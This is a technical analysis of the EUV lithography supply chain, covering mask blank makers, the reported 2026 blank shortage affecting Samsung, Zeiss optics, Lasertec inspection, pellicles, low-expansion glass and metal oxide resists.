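A mask maker can repair the absorber but not the multilayer. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told Semiconductor Engineering that a mask can tolerate a few multilayer defects if they are small enough or if the absorber covers them. The blank maker records where each defect lies. Before writing the mask, the mask maker shifts the pattern slightly so that the defects lie under absorber that will stay on the mask, where no light reaches them.

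The method works well only when there are few defects. If the absorber covers half the surface, a given position of the pattern has a one-in-eight chance of hiding three randomly placed defects. A mask maker who can choose among 20 independent positions has a 93% chance of finding one that hides all three. With ten defects, the chance drops to 2%. A layer of contact holes leaves most of the absorber in place and so hides more defects, which means it can use a blank that would be useless for another layer.

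Blank makers had reduced the number of defects per blank from hundreds to single figures by about 2018. If a process left an average of three defects per blank, scattered at random, only 5% of blanks would have none, but 65% would have three or fewer. Hiding a few defects on each blank can therefore make the yield workable without a cleaner process.

Yield also limits output. Akiki said that a blank maker can reduce defects by taking more time over each plate, while customers want the machines "running every second". A company that rushes to fill extra orders risks scrapping more blanks. New materials also lower yield for a time. Akiki expected replacing the present multilayer with one containing ruthenium to take three to five years, because the maker would have to relearn how to control the deposition and its defects.

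The usually quoted price of more than $100,000 for a blank with tight specifications and actinic inspection comes from analysts who spoke to Semiconductor Engineering when EUV production was just beginning. They said this was roughly ten times the price of an optical blank, and that research blanks with looser specifications cost far less. Akiki expected prices to fall as the technology matured, but since then chipmakers have asked for cleaner blanks and demand has outgrown supply. Hoya's annual review gives growth rates but no prices, so the old figure is useful only as an order of magnitude. At $100,000 each, the 26 or so EUV blanks for one set of 2 nm masks would cost about $2.6 million. That is small next to the cost of designing such a chip, so a late or defective blank would hurt a chipmaker much more than a high price would.

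### Two suppliers

Hoya was already a leading maker of optical blanks when it began its EUV project in 2000. It had a prototype in 2006, a pilot line in 2012 and high-volume production in 2020. AGC, a glassmaker formerly called Asahi Glass, was new to the mask industry. It started in 2003, when chipmakers hoped to use EUV by 2010, and in 2017 it showed blanks that met the industry's requirements. *EUV mask technologies* reports these dates from the two companies and concludes that many others tried but only these two succeeded in supplying mass production.

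Entering the market would take less time today than these histories suggest. Much of the delay occurred because EUV lithography wasn't ready, so there was little reason to build large plants. In the year to June 2020, EUV accounted for less than 2% of the 558,834 masks that ten mask makers reported delivering. Hoya and AGC also had to develop their processes before anyone sold an actinic blank inspection machine for volume production. A newcomer can now buy better equipment and can see that the market exists. But both companies shared the early risk with customers and with research consortia in Japan and the United States, and a newcomer has to catch up with rivals that keep learning from the blanks they ship.

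In its *Review of Operations* for fiscal 2025, Hoya claims an "exceptionally high market share" and reports no significant change during the year, but concedes that customers "may gradually move toward multi-sourcing for EUV mask blanks". The company intends to keep its lead by staying ahead at the most advanced nodes, where a second supplier would find it hardest to qualify. Hoya could then keep supplying blanks for the layers that matter most to makers of AI chips, while rivals supply those for less demanding layers.

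Hoya expects the market for EUV blanks to grow by more than 10% a year in the medium term. It is building a plant next to its existing one in Singapore, with an initial investment of about ¥42 billion, and plans to start operations in fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029). An export ban on blanks made in Japan would not by itself cover those made in Singapore, so it would stop less of Hoya's supply if the company moved more production there. The Japanese government might still try to restrict the materials or technology that the plant gets from Japan.

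The United States also has leverage over the supply of EUV mask blanks. Jinho Ahn, a professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korean trade publication TheElec that no company could make EUV blanks without ion beam deposition machines from the American firm Veeco, and that most Japanese blank makers used them. An American refusal to sell these machines could therefore delay any new blank plant, in Japan or elsewhere.

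### The shortage of November 2026

According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, The Elec reported on 10 November 2026 that Hoya would not have enough capacity in 2027 to meet the growing needs of Samsung and other customers. According to Eastmoney's fuller account of the Korean report, *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026), Samsung's purchasing department simulated 2027 production and concluded that it would need many more EUV blanks. Samsung asked Hoya to increase deliveries, but Hoya replied that other chipmakers' demand was also rising sharply and it could hardly meet the request in full.

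The story relies on unnamed people in the Korean semiconductor industry, some of whom may want to press Hoya for more blanks or promote a Korean supplier. Hoya's published results confirm that the market is tight, but not that the exchange between Samsung and Hoya took place. Hoya's sales of EUV blanks grew by more than 25% in the July to September quarter from a year earlier, and the company said one new plant might not be enough to meet demand.

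Samsung will use about 5,500 EUV blanks in 2026 and expects the number to grow by about 25% a year for three years. This would give roughly 6,900 in 2027, 8,600 in 2028 and 10,700 in 2029. One cause is that each new process prints more layers with EUV, as the same Korean account shows:

| Samsung process | EUV masks needed |
| --- | --- |
| DRAM, 1b | 4 to 5 |
| DRAM, 1c | 6 to 7 |
| DRAM, 1d (volume production due in the second half of 2027) | about 10 |
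| Logic, 4 nm | 15 to 16 |
| Logic, 3 nm | about 20 |
| Logic, 2 nm | 25 to 27 |

A design that moves from 4 nm to 2 nm needs about 68% more EUV masks, and DRAM that moves from 1c to 1d needs about 54% more. Samsung's forecast implies growth of 95% over three years. Even if every product moved in that time, the process changes would explain much of that growth, but not all. The rest must come from more designs, test masks and extra copies, since a fab that prints the same layer on several scanners at once needs a mask for each.

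The supply of scanners may limit this growth. ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV and advanced DUV scanners by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that this would not be enough, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). If Samsung can't get all the scanners it wants, it may need fewer blanks than it projected in its simulation. However, Hoya's planning assumption of a little over 10% growth a year looks low given its recent sales.

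Samsung has become more dependent on Hoya for EUV mask blanks. It used to buy from Hoya and AGC in a ratio of about 8 to 2, but problems with the quality of AGC's blanks and changes in specifications have since raised Hoya's share to more than 90%. Industry estimates put Hoya's share of the whole market at 70% to 75% and AGC's at 20% to 25%, so AGC evidently still sells plenty of blanks to others, though it has become a minor supplier to one of the largest buyers. AGC is still nominally a second source for Samsung, but Samsung would have to resolve the problems with AGC's blanks before it could use them on the scale it once did.

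If Samsung returned to the old split, Hoya would have to increase its supply by much less. If Samsung needs 6,900 blanks in 2027 and buys 90% of them from Hoya, Hoya will have to supply about 6,200, some 1,250 more than 90% of this year's total. At 80%, it would have to supply about 5,500, an increase of only 550. AGC would then have to supply nearly 1,400, well over twice what it now supplies to Samsung, and it's unclear whether it has the capacity. But AGC already makes blanks for mass production, so it is a closer alternative than any company that has yet to qualify.

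Hoya's new Singapore plant will open too late to supply blanks in 2027. By the time the plant opens, Samsung alone expects to need about 3,100 more blanks a year than in 2026, and demand from Hoya's other customers is also growing.

A shortage of blanks mainly delays new chips, because chipmakers can keep using existing masks. They can also choose which products get the blanks they have. Samsung counts 20 EUV masks for a 3 nm process, so five complete sets for one large AI chip would take 100 blanks, less than 2% of what the company uses in a year. Mask makers would need more for tests and rejects, but chipmakers would probably supply an AI chip in high demand before most other products.

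The small numbers also make stockpiling practical in normal times. Half a year's supply for Samsung is 2,750 blanks, which would cost at most $275 million at the old price of $100,000 each, since not all of them are of the best grade. The main risk is that specifications change and make some of the stock obsolete. In a tight market, though, a chipmaker can hardly build a reserve, because it or a competitor needs every available blank now.

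### S&S Tech's attempt to qualify at Samsung

Samsung's best hope for an EUV blank supplier outside Japan is S&S Tech, a Korean company that makes blanks for older lithography. Its plan to install Veeco's deposition machines was an early sign that it was serious about EUV. TheElec, which reported the plan, cited sources who took it to mean that the company had built up enough expertise to make EUV blanks.

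The expected date of its approval has kept moving. In July 2025, DIGITIMES's *Samsung, S&S Tech advance EUV mask localization* reported that the two companies aimed to pass the final quality certification in the second half of that year. In January 2026, Tsai and Kuo's *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process* reported that Samsung was in the final evaluation and might begin using the blanks as early as the second quarter. In April, DIGITIMES's *Samsung tests domestic EUV masks to cut Japan reliance at 4nm* reported that Samsung had started testing Korean blanks on its 4 nm production line. In November the evaluation was still in its final stage. The films had met the main requirements, but the blanks still had too many particles, according to Eastmoney.

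It makes sense that particles are the last obstacle, because they are rare and fall at random. The thickness and reflectivity of the films vary little across a plate or between plates, so a supplier can measure them on a few samples and adjust its machines. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of blanks had an unacceptable defect, Samsung would have to check about 300 without finding a bad one. It would have to redo part of this testing each time S&S Tech changed its process to reduce particles.

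The blank also has to work as a mask. The mask maker writes and etches a pattern in it, and an absorber with a slightly different composition may etch at a different rate. It may also change the phase of the light, in which case the chipmaker has to recalculate the small corrections it makes to the pattern. The fab then prints wafers with the new mask and compares them with wafers printed with a mask made from a Hoya blank. Akiki said that blanks have to be ready a couple of years before volume production, since chipmakers need masks to develop the process. A supplier that qualifies at 4 nm in 2026 or 2027 would therefore be supplying a process that Samsung introduced years ago, and it may have to qualify again at 2 nm.

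Samsung can introduce a new blank more cautiously than a new resist. It can put one mask for one undemanding layer into production and keep a copy on a Hoya blank in reserve. If the new mask prints badly, the fab may lose the wafers already exposed, but it can switch to the Hoya copy without changing the rest of the process.

If S&S Tech passes, Samsung will use Korean EUV blanks in production for the first time. The gain would be modest at first. Even 10% of Samsung's expected needs in 2027 would be nearly 700 blanks, and S&S Tech is likely to reject many of the plates it makes because it has only just brought particles under control. It would also need glass, inspection equipment and American deposition machines. A Korean alternative for the glass is at an early stage. Taihan Fiberoptics has patented a low-expansion glass, made prototypes and begun talks with a Korean blank maker, according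 to Lee in *대한광통신, EUV용 유리기판 제조 기술 확보*.

### What became of Applied Materials' plan

Around 2018, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, seemed the most likely third supplier. It was developing blanks at a facility in Singapore and gave talks about harder coatings for the back of the plate, sharper boundaries between the films, and thinner absorbers. It had not formally announced plans to sell blanks, and Semiconductor Engineering noted that the company might skip the then-current generation.

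Applied had not become a volume supplier by November 2024, when *EUV mask technologies* named only AGC and Hoya. The market shares reported two years later also leave little or no share for Applied. It is unclear whether the company dropped the plan or kept it as a research project.

The small size of the market at the time may explain why Applied did not become a supplier. A survey put deliveries of EUV masks at 2,185 in 2018. If each had used a $100,000 blank, the market would have been worth about $220 million, and two experienced companies already shared it. Applied would also have had only a handful of chipmakers as customers. The case for entry is better now that Samsung alone uses two and a half times as many blanks as the whole industry did then. But Applied's absence suggests that money and skill in depositing thin films are not enough to bring a third supplier into the market quickly.

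### Would 12-inch masks help newcomers?

Longer masks would let High-NA scanners print without stitching, but they require a new 6-by-12-inch blank. ASML (2026) announced on 8 September that Samsung was joining the initiative. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung to adopt ASML's High NA EUV for memory chips by 2028* calls the group the Large Size Mask Consortium and says its members will do joint research and set standards. SK Hynix, another Korean memory maker, is considering joining, according to Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help*.

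ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, expects the larger masks to make High-NA scanners 40% more productive, about the gain from avoiding stitching. According to Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*, TSMC plans to begin qualifying suppliers by 2031, along with the pilot line. Suppliers will therefore have to prove themselves well before the 2033 target for full readiness.

Doubling a blank's area doubles the expected number of defects if the process stays equally clean. If 60% of 6-inch blanks have no defects, only 36% of the larger ones will. The maker also has to polish the longer plate to the same flatness.

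The change from 6-inch to 12-inch blanks gives newcomers a chance to enter the market because nobody has a qualified 12-inch blank. Hoya and AGC will also have to re-equip, so their existing lines will give them less of an advantage than at 6 inches. With common standards, newcomers would also know what to build. AGC entered the business during an earlier change of technology.

The earlier change to EUV was much more radical than a move to 12-inch blanks would be, however. Blank makers had to switch from a chromium film on clear glass to a mirror of 80 or more films, and Hoya, the established leader, still won most of the market. Of the seven leading mask suppliers that *EUV mask technologies* studied, five had already been strong in the older technology. A 12-inch blank would use the same kinds of film as a 6-inch one, so Hoya and AGC should be able to apply what they know about defects.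 They can also pay for its development from current sales.

The cost will discourage newcomers more than incumbents. Seven companies answered questions about larger masks anonymously in August 2024. One estimated that it would need two and a half to three years from start to product, and another wanted to know the requirements three to four years before release. Several doubted that the investment would pay off. Most of the seven make tools, so a blank maker's timetable may differ, but on these figures suppliers would have to commit around 2027 or 2028 to be ready for the pilot line. Hoya will be trying to expand its 6-inch output in the same years.

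Evertiq's *ASML, TSMC to advance transition to large-format EUV photomasks* (2026) quotes Fouquet as saying that mask suppliers have given the plan strong initial support. The suppliers will spend little on it until they have to order machines. If Hoya and AGC hesitate because they are short of capacity, chipmakers might help pay for a third supplier, which is probably a newcomer's best chance. Without that help, the new format is more likely to extend the two companies' lead into the 2030s than to end it.

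## EUV optics, mask inspection and pellicles

Japanese companies make nearly all EUV mask blanks, but none makes the mirrors that light the finished mask and project its pattern onto the wafer. Those come from Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of the German optics company Zeiss. Japanese companies supply mask inspection machines, pellicles (very thin membranes that keep particles off a mask during exposure) and glass that hardly expands when it warms.

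### Zeiss and the scanner's mirrors

ASML's *Annual Report 2025* names Carl Zeiss SMT as the sole supplier of the mirrors, illuminators and collectors in its scanners. The two companies have an exclusive arrangement, and Zeiss's capacity limits the number of scanners ASML can build. ASML warns investors that if Zeiss ended the relationship or couldn't make optics for a prolonged period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists Berliner Glas, a German firm that ASML owns, as a mirror supplier, but ASML's statement about Zeiss implies that Berliner Glas doesn't make the mirrors that form the image.

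Zeiss delivers the optics for a standard EUV scanner as two modules. According to Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age*, the illumination system, which spreads light evenly over the mask, has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tons. The projection optics have about 20,000 parts and weigh 2 tons. Zeiss also makes the collector, the large mirror that gathers light at the source.

The mirrors have to be smooth to less than the width of an atom. A bump of height h on a mirror shortens the light's path by 2h, just as a bump on a blank does. A common rule in optics, the Maréchal criterion, holds that an image is close to perfect if the typical (root-mean-square) path error of the whole system stays below a fourteenth of the wavelength, which is 0.96 nm for EUV light. If the errors of six projection mirrors are independent, they grow with the square root of six:

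2h · √6 ≤ λ / 14

This gives a typical error of no more than 0.2 nm per mirror, and chipmakers want a smaller one. Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were as large as Germany, the highest bump would be 0.1 mm high. Germany is roughly 850 km long, so the bump on a mirror half a metre across would be 0.06 nm high. The comparison is publicity, but the company's slides for a technical workshop, ZEISS (2024), give a similar figure of less than 0.1 nm for High-NA mirrors.

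Mirror makers have to measure surface errors before they can polish them out. Peter Kürz, who runs Zeiss's High-NA business, said in Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* that Zeiss and ASML had to develop the necessary measuring equipment because it did not exist. High-NA mirrors are about twice as large and ten times as heavy as standard ones. Zeiss measures them in vacuum chambers five metres across, with an instrument that weighs about 150 tons. A competitor would have to build similar equipment before it could make a good enough mirror. Zeiss took 17 years to get from its first EUV workshop in 1995 to delivering its first series-produced optics in 2012, although for part of that time the industry was waiting for a strong enough light source.

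A rival's coatings would have to be as good as its polishing. If the scanner's ten mirrors and the mask each reflect 70% of the light, the share that reaches the wafer is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Suppose a rival's ten mirrors reflected 67% instead. Its scanner would deliver 35% less light to the wafer, and with the same source and resist each exposure would take about 55% longer. The number of mirrors matters even more. In 2011, slides by Carl Zeiss SMT sketched eight-mirror projection optics as one route to finer printing, but two extra mirrors would have cost half the light.

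A halt at Zeiss would stop ASML from building new scanners almost at once, but scanners already in fabs would keep printing because all their optics except the collector are durable. The collector wears out and only Zeiss supplies it, so a long halt would eventually cut output from existing fabs as well. The German government, not the Japanese, has jurisdiction over this supply.

### Why Nikon and Canon do not sell EUV scanners

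Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s and still compete with ASML in DUV scanners. Hiroo Kinoshita, a Japanese engineer at the telephone company NTT, was among the first to propose what became EUV lithography, but neither Nikon nor Canon sells an EUV scanner. CSET's history attributes this to several causes.

Canon and Nikon each first bet on a technology other than EUV. Canon invested heavily in a form of X-ray lithography that it abandoned in 2001. Nikon worked on printing with electrons alongside EUV and gave up the electron project in 2005 because the method would never print wafers fast enough.

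American policy also held Japanese toolmakers back. In 1997, Intel and other companies formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to research at American national laboratories in return for the rights to the results. The consortium's former head later wrote that the US government had prevented it from licensing Japanese toolmakers, and that this kept real competition in EUV from developing. ASML was allowed to join in 1999 after promising to build a factory in the United States, buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers and share the results of its European research.

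The exclusion can't be the whole explanation, since Japan had its own publicly funded programme and Nikon did build EUV machines. At a symposium in early 2011, Katsuhiko Murakami of Nikon showed results from one of these machines, the EUV1. He also said Nikon had found ways to print lines about 20 nm wide with DUV light because so much around the EUV scanner was not ready. This was a reasonable hedge for a company with a strong DUV business. Canon had already stopped pursuing EUV by 2009, and Nikon stopped later in 2011.

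ASML and Nikon had quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001, but ASML's first preproduction system, shipped in 2010, cost $120 million. Even ASML was short of cash, and in 2012 it raised money from its largest customers. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. Nikon would have needed backing on a similar scale, but the three chipmakers with the most to spend had put their money into its competitor.

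Canon has instead developed nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist like a stamp. Canon claims that its machines can already make 5 nm chips, cost far less than ASML's and use much less power (Fortune, 2024). It is aiming for 2 nm. Van Gerven (2025), in *Nanoimprint lithography won’t compete with EUV anytime soon*, reports a much less favourable analysis by SemiAnalysis, which found several problems with no clear solution. Nanoimprint is therefore not an alternative to ASML's scanners for makers of AI chips, and Japan makes no EUV scanners whose supply it could restrict.

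Nikon has spent more than 20 years improving EUV mirrors with Lasertec, a company in Yokohama that uses them to inspect masks.

### How Lasertec's machines find hidden defects

In 2001, Lasertec began working on actinic inspection, which uses light of the same 13.5 nm wavelength as the scanner. It released the ABICS E100, its first actinic machine for inspecting mask blanks in volume production, in 2017. Lasertec (2025) describes the ACTIS A150, released in 2019, as the world's first actinic machine for inspecting patterned masks.

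The blank inspection machine uses dark-field imaging. It shines EUV light on the blank and blocks the beam that a perfect mirror would send back, so that only scattered light reaches the camera. Flat areas look black, while a bump scatters light and appears as a bright dot, even if it is too narrow for the camera to show its shape.

Ordinary DUV inspection can miss the same bump for two reasons. First, a 1 nm bump shifts the phase of reflected 193 nm light by less than 4 degrees, compared with 53 degrees for EUV light. Second, DUV light reflects mainly from the top of the multilayer. If the films gradually smooth over a speck at the bottom, the surface may look almost flat while the films underneath are still bent. EUV light goes deep enough to reveal the distortion.

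One inspection takes 45 minutes, according to *EUV mask technologies*. A machine that ran 70% of the time could check about 8,000 blanks a year, more than the 5,500 Samsung expects to use in 2026. Blank makers need more capacity than this suggests, because they also inspect plates they later reject and probably inspect some plates more than once. Even so, a few dozen machines would probably be plenty for the whole industry.

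Patterned masks need a different machine because the pattern scatters light. ACTIS takes an image of the mask and compares it either with another copy of the same die on the mask or with the design data. A die as large as one of Rubin's leaves no room on the mask for a second copy, so the machine has to use the design data. This is harder because software must first predict how a perfect mask would look under EUV light.

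Actinic inspection shows a defect roughly as the scanner will image it, which is its advantage over DUV inspection. In *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography*, Min (2024) used an ACTIS machine on masks for memory and logic chips. It identified defects that would print, raised fewer false alarms than DUV inspection, and found phase defects. *EUV mask technologies* reports a 4.7-fold improvement in image performance over DUV. Min worked in cooperation with Lasertec, so these are not fully independent tests, but the physics gives good reason to expect a large improvement.

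ACTIS can also inspect a mask with its pellicle on. Masks pick up dirt in use, so a fab has to recheck them from time to time. Many EUV pellicles let little DUV light through, so the fab would have to take such a pellicle off to use a DUV machine, which risks dropping particles on the mask. An overview of the company's products, Lasertec (2022), shows machines at the fab as well as at the blank maker and the mask shop. In October 2025, Lasertec announced the A200HiT, a faster version of ACTIS for fabs.

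### How far other tools can replace them

In August 2024, Lasertec was still the only company selling machines for actinic inspection of patterned masks. Its main competitor, the American company KLA, was developing its own EUV machine, the 7xx series. *EUV mask technologies* reports that customers were eager for it and expected it to cost less to use than Lasertec's and to cover a larger area at a time. Even if KLA has since finished it, chipmakers would need time to qualify it, so Lasertec probably still holds most of this market. Lasertec has also introduced the A300, which inspects High-NA masks through the pellicle (Lasertec 2023).

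KLA already sells two other kinds of machine for inspecting EUV masks. Its 6xx series uses DUV light, and customers have used it on advanced masks for years. Its 8xx series scans the mask with many electron beams at once, which show the edges of the absorber in finer detail than light can. KLA and Samsung have jointly reported that the 8xx series is fast enough for volume production and can check High-NA masks. But electron beams reveal little about what lies deep in the multilayer, and the machine can't inspect a mask through its pellicle. It can therefore replace ACTIS for finding errors in the pattern, but not for finding buried defects or rechecking a mask in use.

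Zeiss makes a third kind of machine, AIMS EUV, which does use 13.5 nm light. This microscope reproduces the scanner's image of a small spot on the mask to show whether a known defect will print. Searching a whole mask with it would take far too long, but Zeiss's optics and experience make the company a plausible competitor in actinic inspection. The first AIMS EUV machine took five years from the start of the project in 2011 to delivery in 2016, which gives some idea of how long a new actinic inspection machine might take.

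A fab can also check a mask without an inspection machine by printing test wafers. If the same fault appears at the same place in every exposure, it comes from the mask. This method takes up scanner time and catches the problem late, but it works for any kind of defect that prints. TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2019, the same year Lasertec released its first machine for inspecting patterned masks, so early EUV production can hardly have depended on that machine.

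Without actinic inspection, chip production would continue at lower yield. The loss would affect blank makers most, because they would no longer know where all the buried defects were. Mask makers could not hide defects under the absorber without knowing their positions, so more finished masks would be unusable.

Inspection machines are durable, so companies that already own them could keep using them under a Japanese export ban until they needed parts or service. The ban would do more damage to companies that had yet to buy one. S&S Tech, the Korean company that hopes to end Samsung's dependence on Japanese mask blanks, has to find the same buried defects as Hoya and would probably need Lasertec's machines to find them.

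### Pellicles

A pellicle protects the mask by keeping particles out of focus. If it sits 2.5 mm above the mask in a standard EUV scanner, the cone of light from any one point on the mask is about 0.4 mm wide when it reaches the pellicle. A particle 10 micrometres across blocks only 0.06% of that cone. The same particle directly on the mask would print a spot 2.5 micrometres wide, enough to cover nearly a hundred of the finest lines the scanner can print. A fab that exposed 150 wafers an hour and noticed the spot after eight hours would have spoiled that layer on 1,200 wafers.

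Almost everything absorbs EUV light, so the pellicle membrane has to be only tens of nanometres thick while stretching across the whole mask. It must withstand heat, pressure changes as the mask enters and leaves the vacuum, and rapid movement during exposure. In a near vacuum, such a thin film loses most of its heat by radiation, which rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Doubling the absorbed power therefore raises the absolute temperature by 19%, so a film at 500 °C would reach about 650 °C. A membrane that works with today's light source may therefore fail with a more powerful one. *EUV mask technologies* notes that pellicles can rupture inside the scanner, which puts the machine out of use until engineers have dealt with the damage.

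A pellicle slows production even when it stays intact, because light passes through it on the way to the mask and again on the way back. If the membrane transmits 94% of the light, 88% gets through both passes, and exposures take about 13% longer. At 90% transmission, they take about 23% longer. Chipmakers have to weigh this slowdown against the chips that particles would ruin without a pellicle.

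The Dutch company ASML developed the first commercial EUV pellicles and was for a time the only supplier. In 2019 it licensed the technology to Mitsui Chemicals, which already made pellicles for older lithography, but continued to develop the membranes itself. Mitsui Chemicals (2021) announced the start of commercial production at its Iwakuni-Ohtake works in western Japan. If the Japanese government stopped exports, ASML would still know how to make the membranes, but it or a new licensee would need a plant.

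The next generation of pellicles uses carbon nanotubes, which form an open mesh that transmits more light and tolerates more heat. Mitsui Chemicals (2023) agreed with imec to bring such a pellicle to market for high-power scanners in 2025 or 2026. It transmits more than 94% of the light and is meant for light sources above 600 watts, according to Optics & Photonics News. Mitsui Chemicals (2024) then announced a production line for nanotube pellicles, also at Iwakuni-Ohtake. Bailey's *Mitsui Chemicals to set up mass-production facilities for CNT pellicles* reports that the line was due to be completed in December 2025, with a capacity of 5,000 sheets a year. That is slightly less than the number of blanks Samsung alone uses, and a mask may need several pellicles over its life, so the line could supply only some of the industry's masks.

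Mitsui also has competitors abroad. CSET's list of EUV suppliers includes ASML, Teledyne DALSA in Canada and S&S Tech in South Korea, but it omits Mitsui, so it is not a reliable guide to market share. The listed companies may not have membranes that chipmakers have qualified for the strongest light sources, which makes Mitsui's position stronger for the newest scanners than for older ones.

Pellicles are consumables, so a cutoff would affect a fab once its spares ran out. The fab could then use masks without pellicles and inspect both masks and wafers more often. Yield would fall, but the fab would regain the light that the pellicles had absorbed. The risk would be greatest for large AI chips, because a single particle on a mask for these chips, like a single defect in its blank, can ruin every chip printed with it.

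### Low-expansion glass

Mirrors and mask blanks both need glass that keeps its shape as it warms. The tightest class in the industry's standard for EUV blanks allows an expansion of 5 parts per billion per degree. At that rate, one degree of warming would lengthen a mask's 132 mm pattern by 0.7 nm, or less than 0.2 nm on the wafer. The same glass could be a greater problem in a mirror, which may be many centimetres thick. If part of a 10 cm thick mirror warmed by one degree all the way through, the surface there would rise by 0.5 nm, more than twice the error that the Maréchal criterion allows. A mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that strikes it, so some warming is unavoidable.

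The American company Corning sells ULE 7973, a glass made of silicon dioxide and titanium dioxide that it tailored to EUV masks and optics, according to its *Ultra-Low Expansion (ULE®) Glass*. Tom's Hardware's *Corning's Extreme ULE glass debuts for next-gen High-NA EUV chipmaking* reports that the newer Extreme ULE is meant for High-NA scanners and for later standard scanners with equally strong light sources. Corning also claims that the new glass makes masks less wavy. The German company Schott makes a glass-ceramic called Zerodur, which was used in masks and optics for the first generation of EUV tools. Zeiss therefore has possible suppliers of mirror glass in Germany and the United States and no obvious need to buy it from Japan.

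Japan is better placed in glass for blanks, because AGC makes its own. It is unclear whose glass Hoya uses. If it comes from Corning, the United States could restrict both the glass and the Veeco machines that Hoya needs to coat it. Hoya could buy glass from AGC instead, but it would then rely on its only rival in volume production. It would also have to adjust its polishing to the new glass and requalify the finished blanks with its customers.

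Hoya and AGC can't make blanks without this glass, so a complete cutoff would eventually stop the supply of new masks. But glass keeps indefinitely, and the quantities are small. A 6-inch plate a quarter of an inch thick weighs about 330 grams, so the glass for the 5,500 blanks Samsung uses in a year weighs less than two tons. A blank maker could store several years' supply in one room, though the glass might become unusable if customers changed the specification.

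## JSR and metal oxide resists

A newcomer has little hope of quickly catching up with JSR or Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) in chemically amplified resist, but it might start on more equal terms with a different chemistry. The leading candidate is tin-based metal oxide resist. The American start-up Inpria pioneered it, and JSR bought Inpria in 2021. A Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024 and agreed in November 2026 to sell it to Mitsui Chemicals. JSR is therefore a good test of whether new chemistry can end the dependence on Japan, and of what the Japanese government does to keep the country's position.

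### A film that hardens in the light

*Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* (Dorney, Pollentier and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a simple metal oxide resist at the research institute imec. The resist's molecules are cages of twelve tin atoms joined by oxygen. Each tin atom carries a butyl group, a chain of four carbon atoms. EUV light and the electrons it frees break bonds between tin and carbon, and the butyl groups escape as gas. During the bake that follows, the tin atoms that lost their groups bond to neighbouring cages through oxygen, forming a dense network that the developer can't dissolve. The exposed parts therefore stay on the wafer when the developer washes away the rest.

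The researchers found octane, which has eight carbon atoms, in the gas released during exposure. Pairs of loose four-carbon butyl groups had evidently joined. This supports the view that the carbon-tin bond splits evenly, leaving one electron on each atom.

Because no acid spreads through the film, the image should blur less. But the resist also lacks the amplification that acid provides, so it has to compensate by absorbing more light. Inpria claims that tin oxide absorbs EUV light about five times as efficiently as organic resist, according to Tom's Hardware. Five times the typical organic coefficient would be 24 per micrometre. A film 22 nm thick, similar to those at imec, would then absorb

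1 − e^(−24 × 0.022) ≈ 0.41

or 41% of the light, compared with 15% for a 35 nm organic film. At a dose of 30 mJ/cm², a 20 × 20 nm square would absorb about 3,300 photons instead of 1,250, and the random variation would fall from 2.8% to 1.7%. High-NA scanners need thinner films, which makes the advantage more valuable. A 10 nm film would absorb 21% of the light if it were tin oxide and about 5% if it were organic.

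A resist that absorbs more photons doesn't necessarily need a lower dose. Dorney and colleagues used a dose of 35 mJ/cm², which left half the film's thickness after development, and they exposed a broad area evenly instead of printing a fine pattern. Commercial products may need less. But higher sensitivity is the first goal in *N1.5向けMORの研究開発*, a project summary from NEDO, the Japanese state agency that subsidises JSR's development of a metal oxide resist for 1.5 nm chips.

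Tin oxide also withstands etching better than organic resist. Inpria, which sells the tin oxide resist, claims 10 to 100 times the resistance. Even a tenfold gain would let a fab use a film thin enough not to collapse. In 2025 Inpria reported printing and etching lines at a pitch of 18 nm, compared with 28 nm in TSMC's N4 process. The imec researchers also report higher absorption and better etch resistance, but don't confirm the size of the gains Inpria claims.

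### Air, waiting time and stray tin

The main difficulty with metal oxide resists is that they keep reacting while a wafer waits between steps, so the width of the printed lines depends on the length of the wait and the surrounding air. Dorney and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial metal oxide resists quickly took up water between exposure and baking. Wafers in a fab don't all wait equally long, because machines handle them one after another and sometimes stop. Two wafers that received the same light can therefore end up with slightly different lines.

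Imec found in experiments that moisture and oxygen affect the loss of butyl groups and the formation of bonds between tin and oxygen. Reactions also occur in unexposed areas, which can leave residue where the developer should have cleared the film. Controlling the air reduces these effects, and a fab might also exploit them. Tom's Hardware reports that imec improved the resist's response to light by adjusting the oxygen level during the bake. But the chipmaker then has to qualify the air along with the resist. Since the track bakes the wafer, a liquid metal oxide resist could tie a fab even more closely to Tokyo Electron.

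Chemists can't yet predict all these effects from the formula. Each tin cage is paired with two small charged groups that balance its charge. When Dorney and colleagues tried three kinds of these groups, the required dose differed significantly. Exposure removed about the same share of butyl groups each time, so the difference probably arises afterward.

Chipmakers also worry about the metal itself. Stray metal atoms can spoil transistors, and tin on the edge or back of a wafer can spread to the next machine. Exposure seems to be a smaller risk, since the gas released at imec was mostly butyl fragments and contained little tin. Still, a fab has to clean the wafers thoroughly and may have to reserve some machines for them.

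The switch would also affect the masks for contact holes. Absorber normally covers most of such a mask and helps to hide defects in the blank. A resist that hardens in the light needs the opposite pattern, with absorber only at the holes. A fab that moved such a layer to metal oxide resist would therefore need new blanks, probably cleaner ones, from Hoya or AGC.

### Lam's dry resist

Lam Research's dry resist is also a metal oxide. In Lam's process, called Aether, a machine feeds the vapour of a tin compound and a second gas into a chamber, where they react to form a film on the wafer. The scanner exposes the film as usual. After a bake, another machine removes the unexposed parts with a reactive gas.

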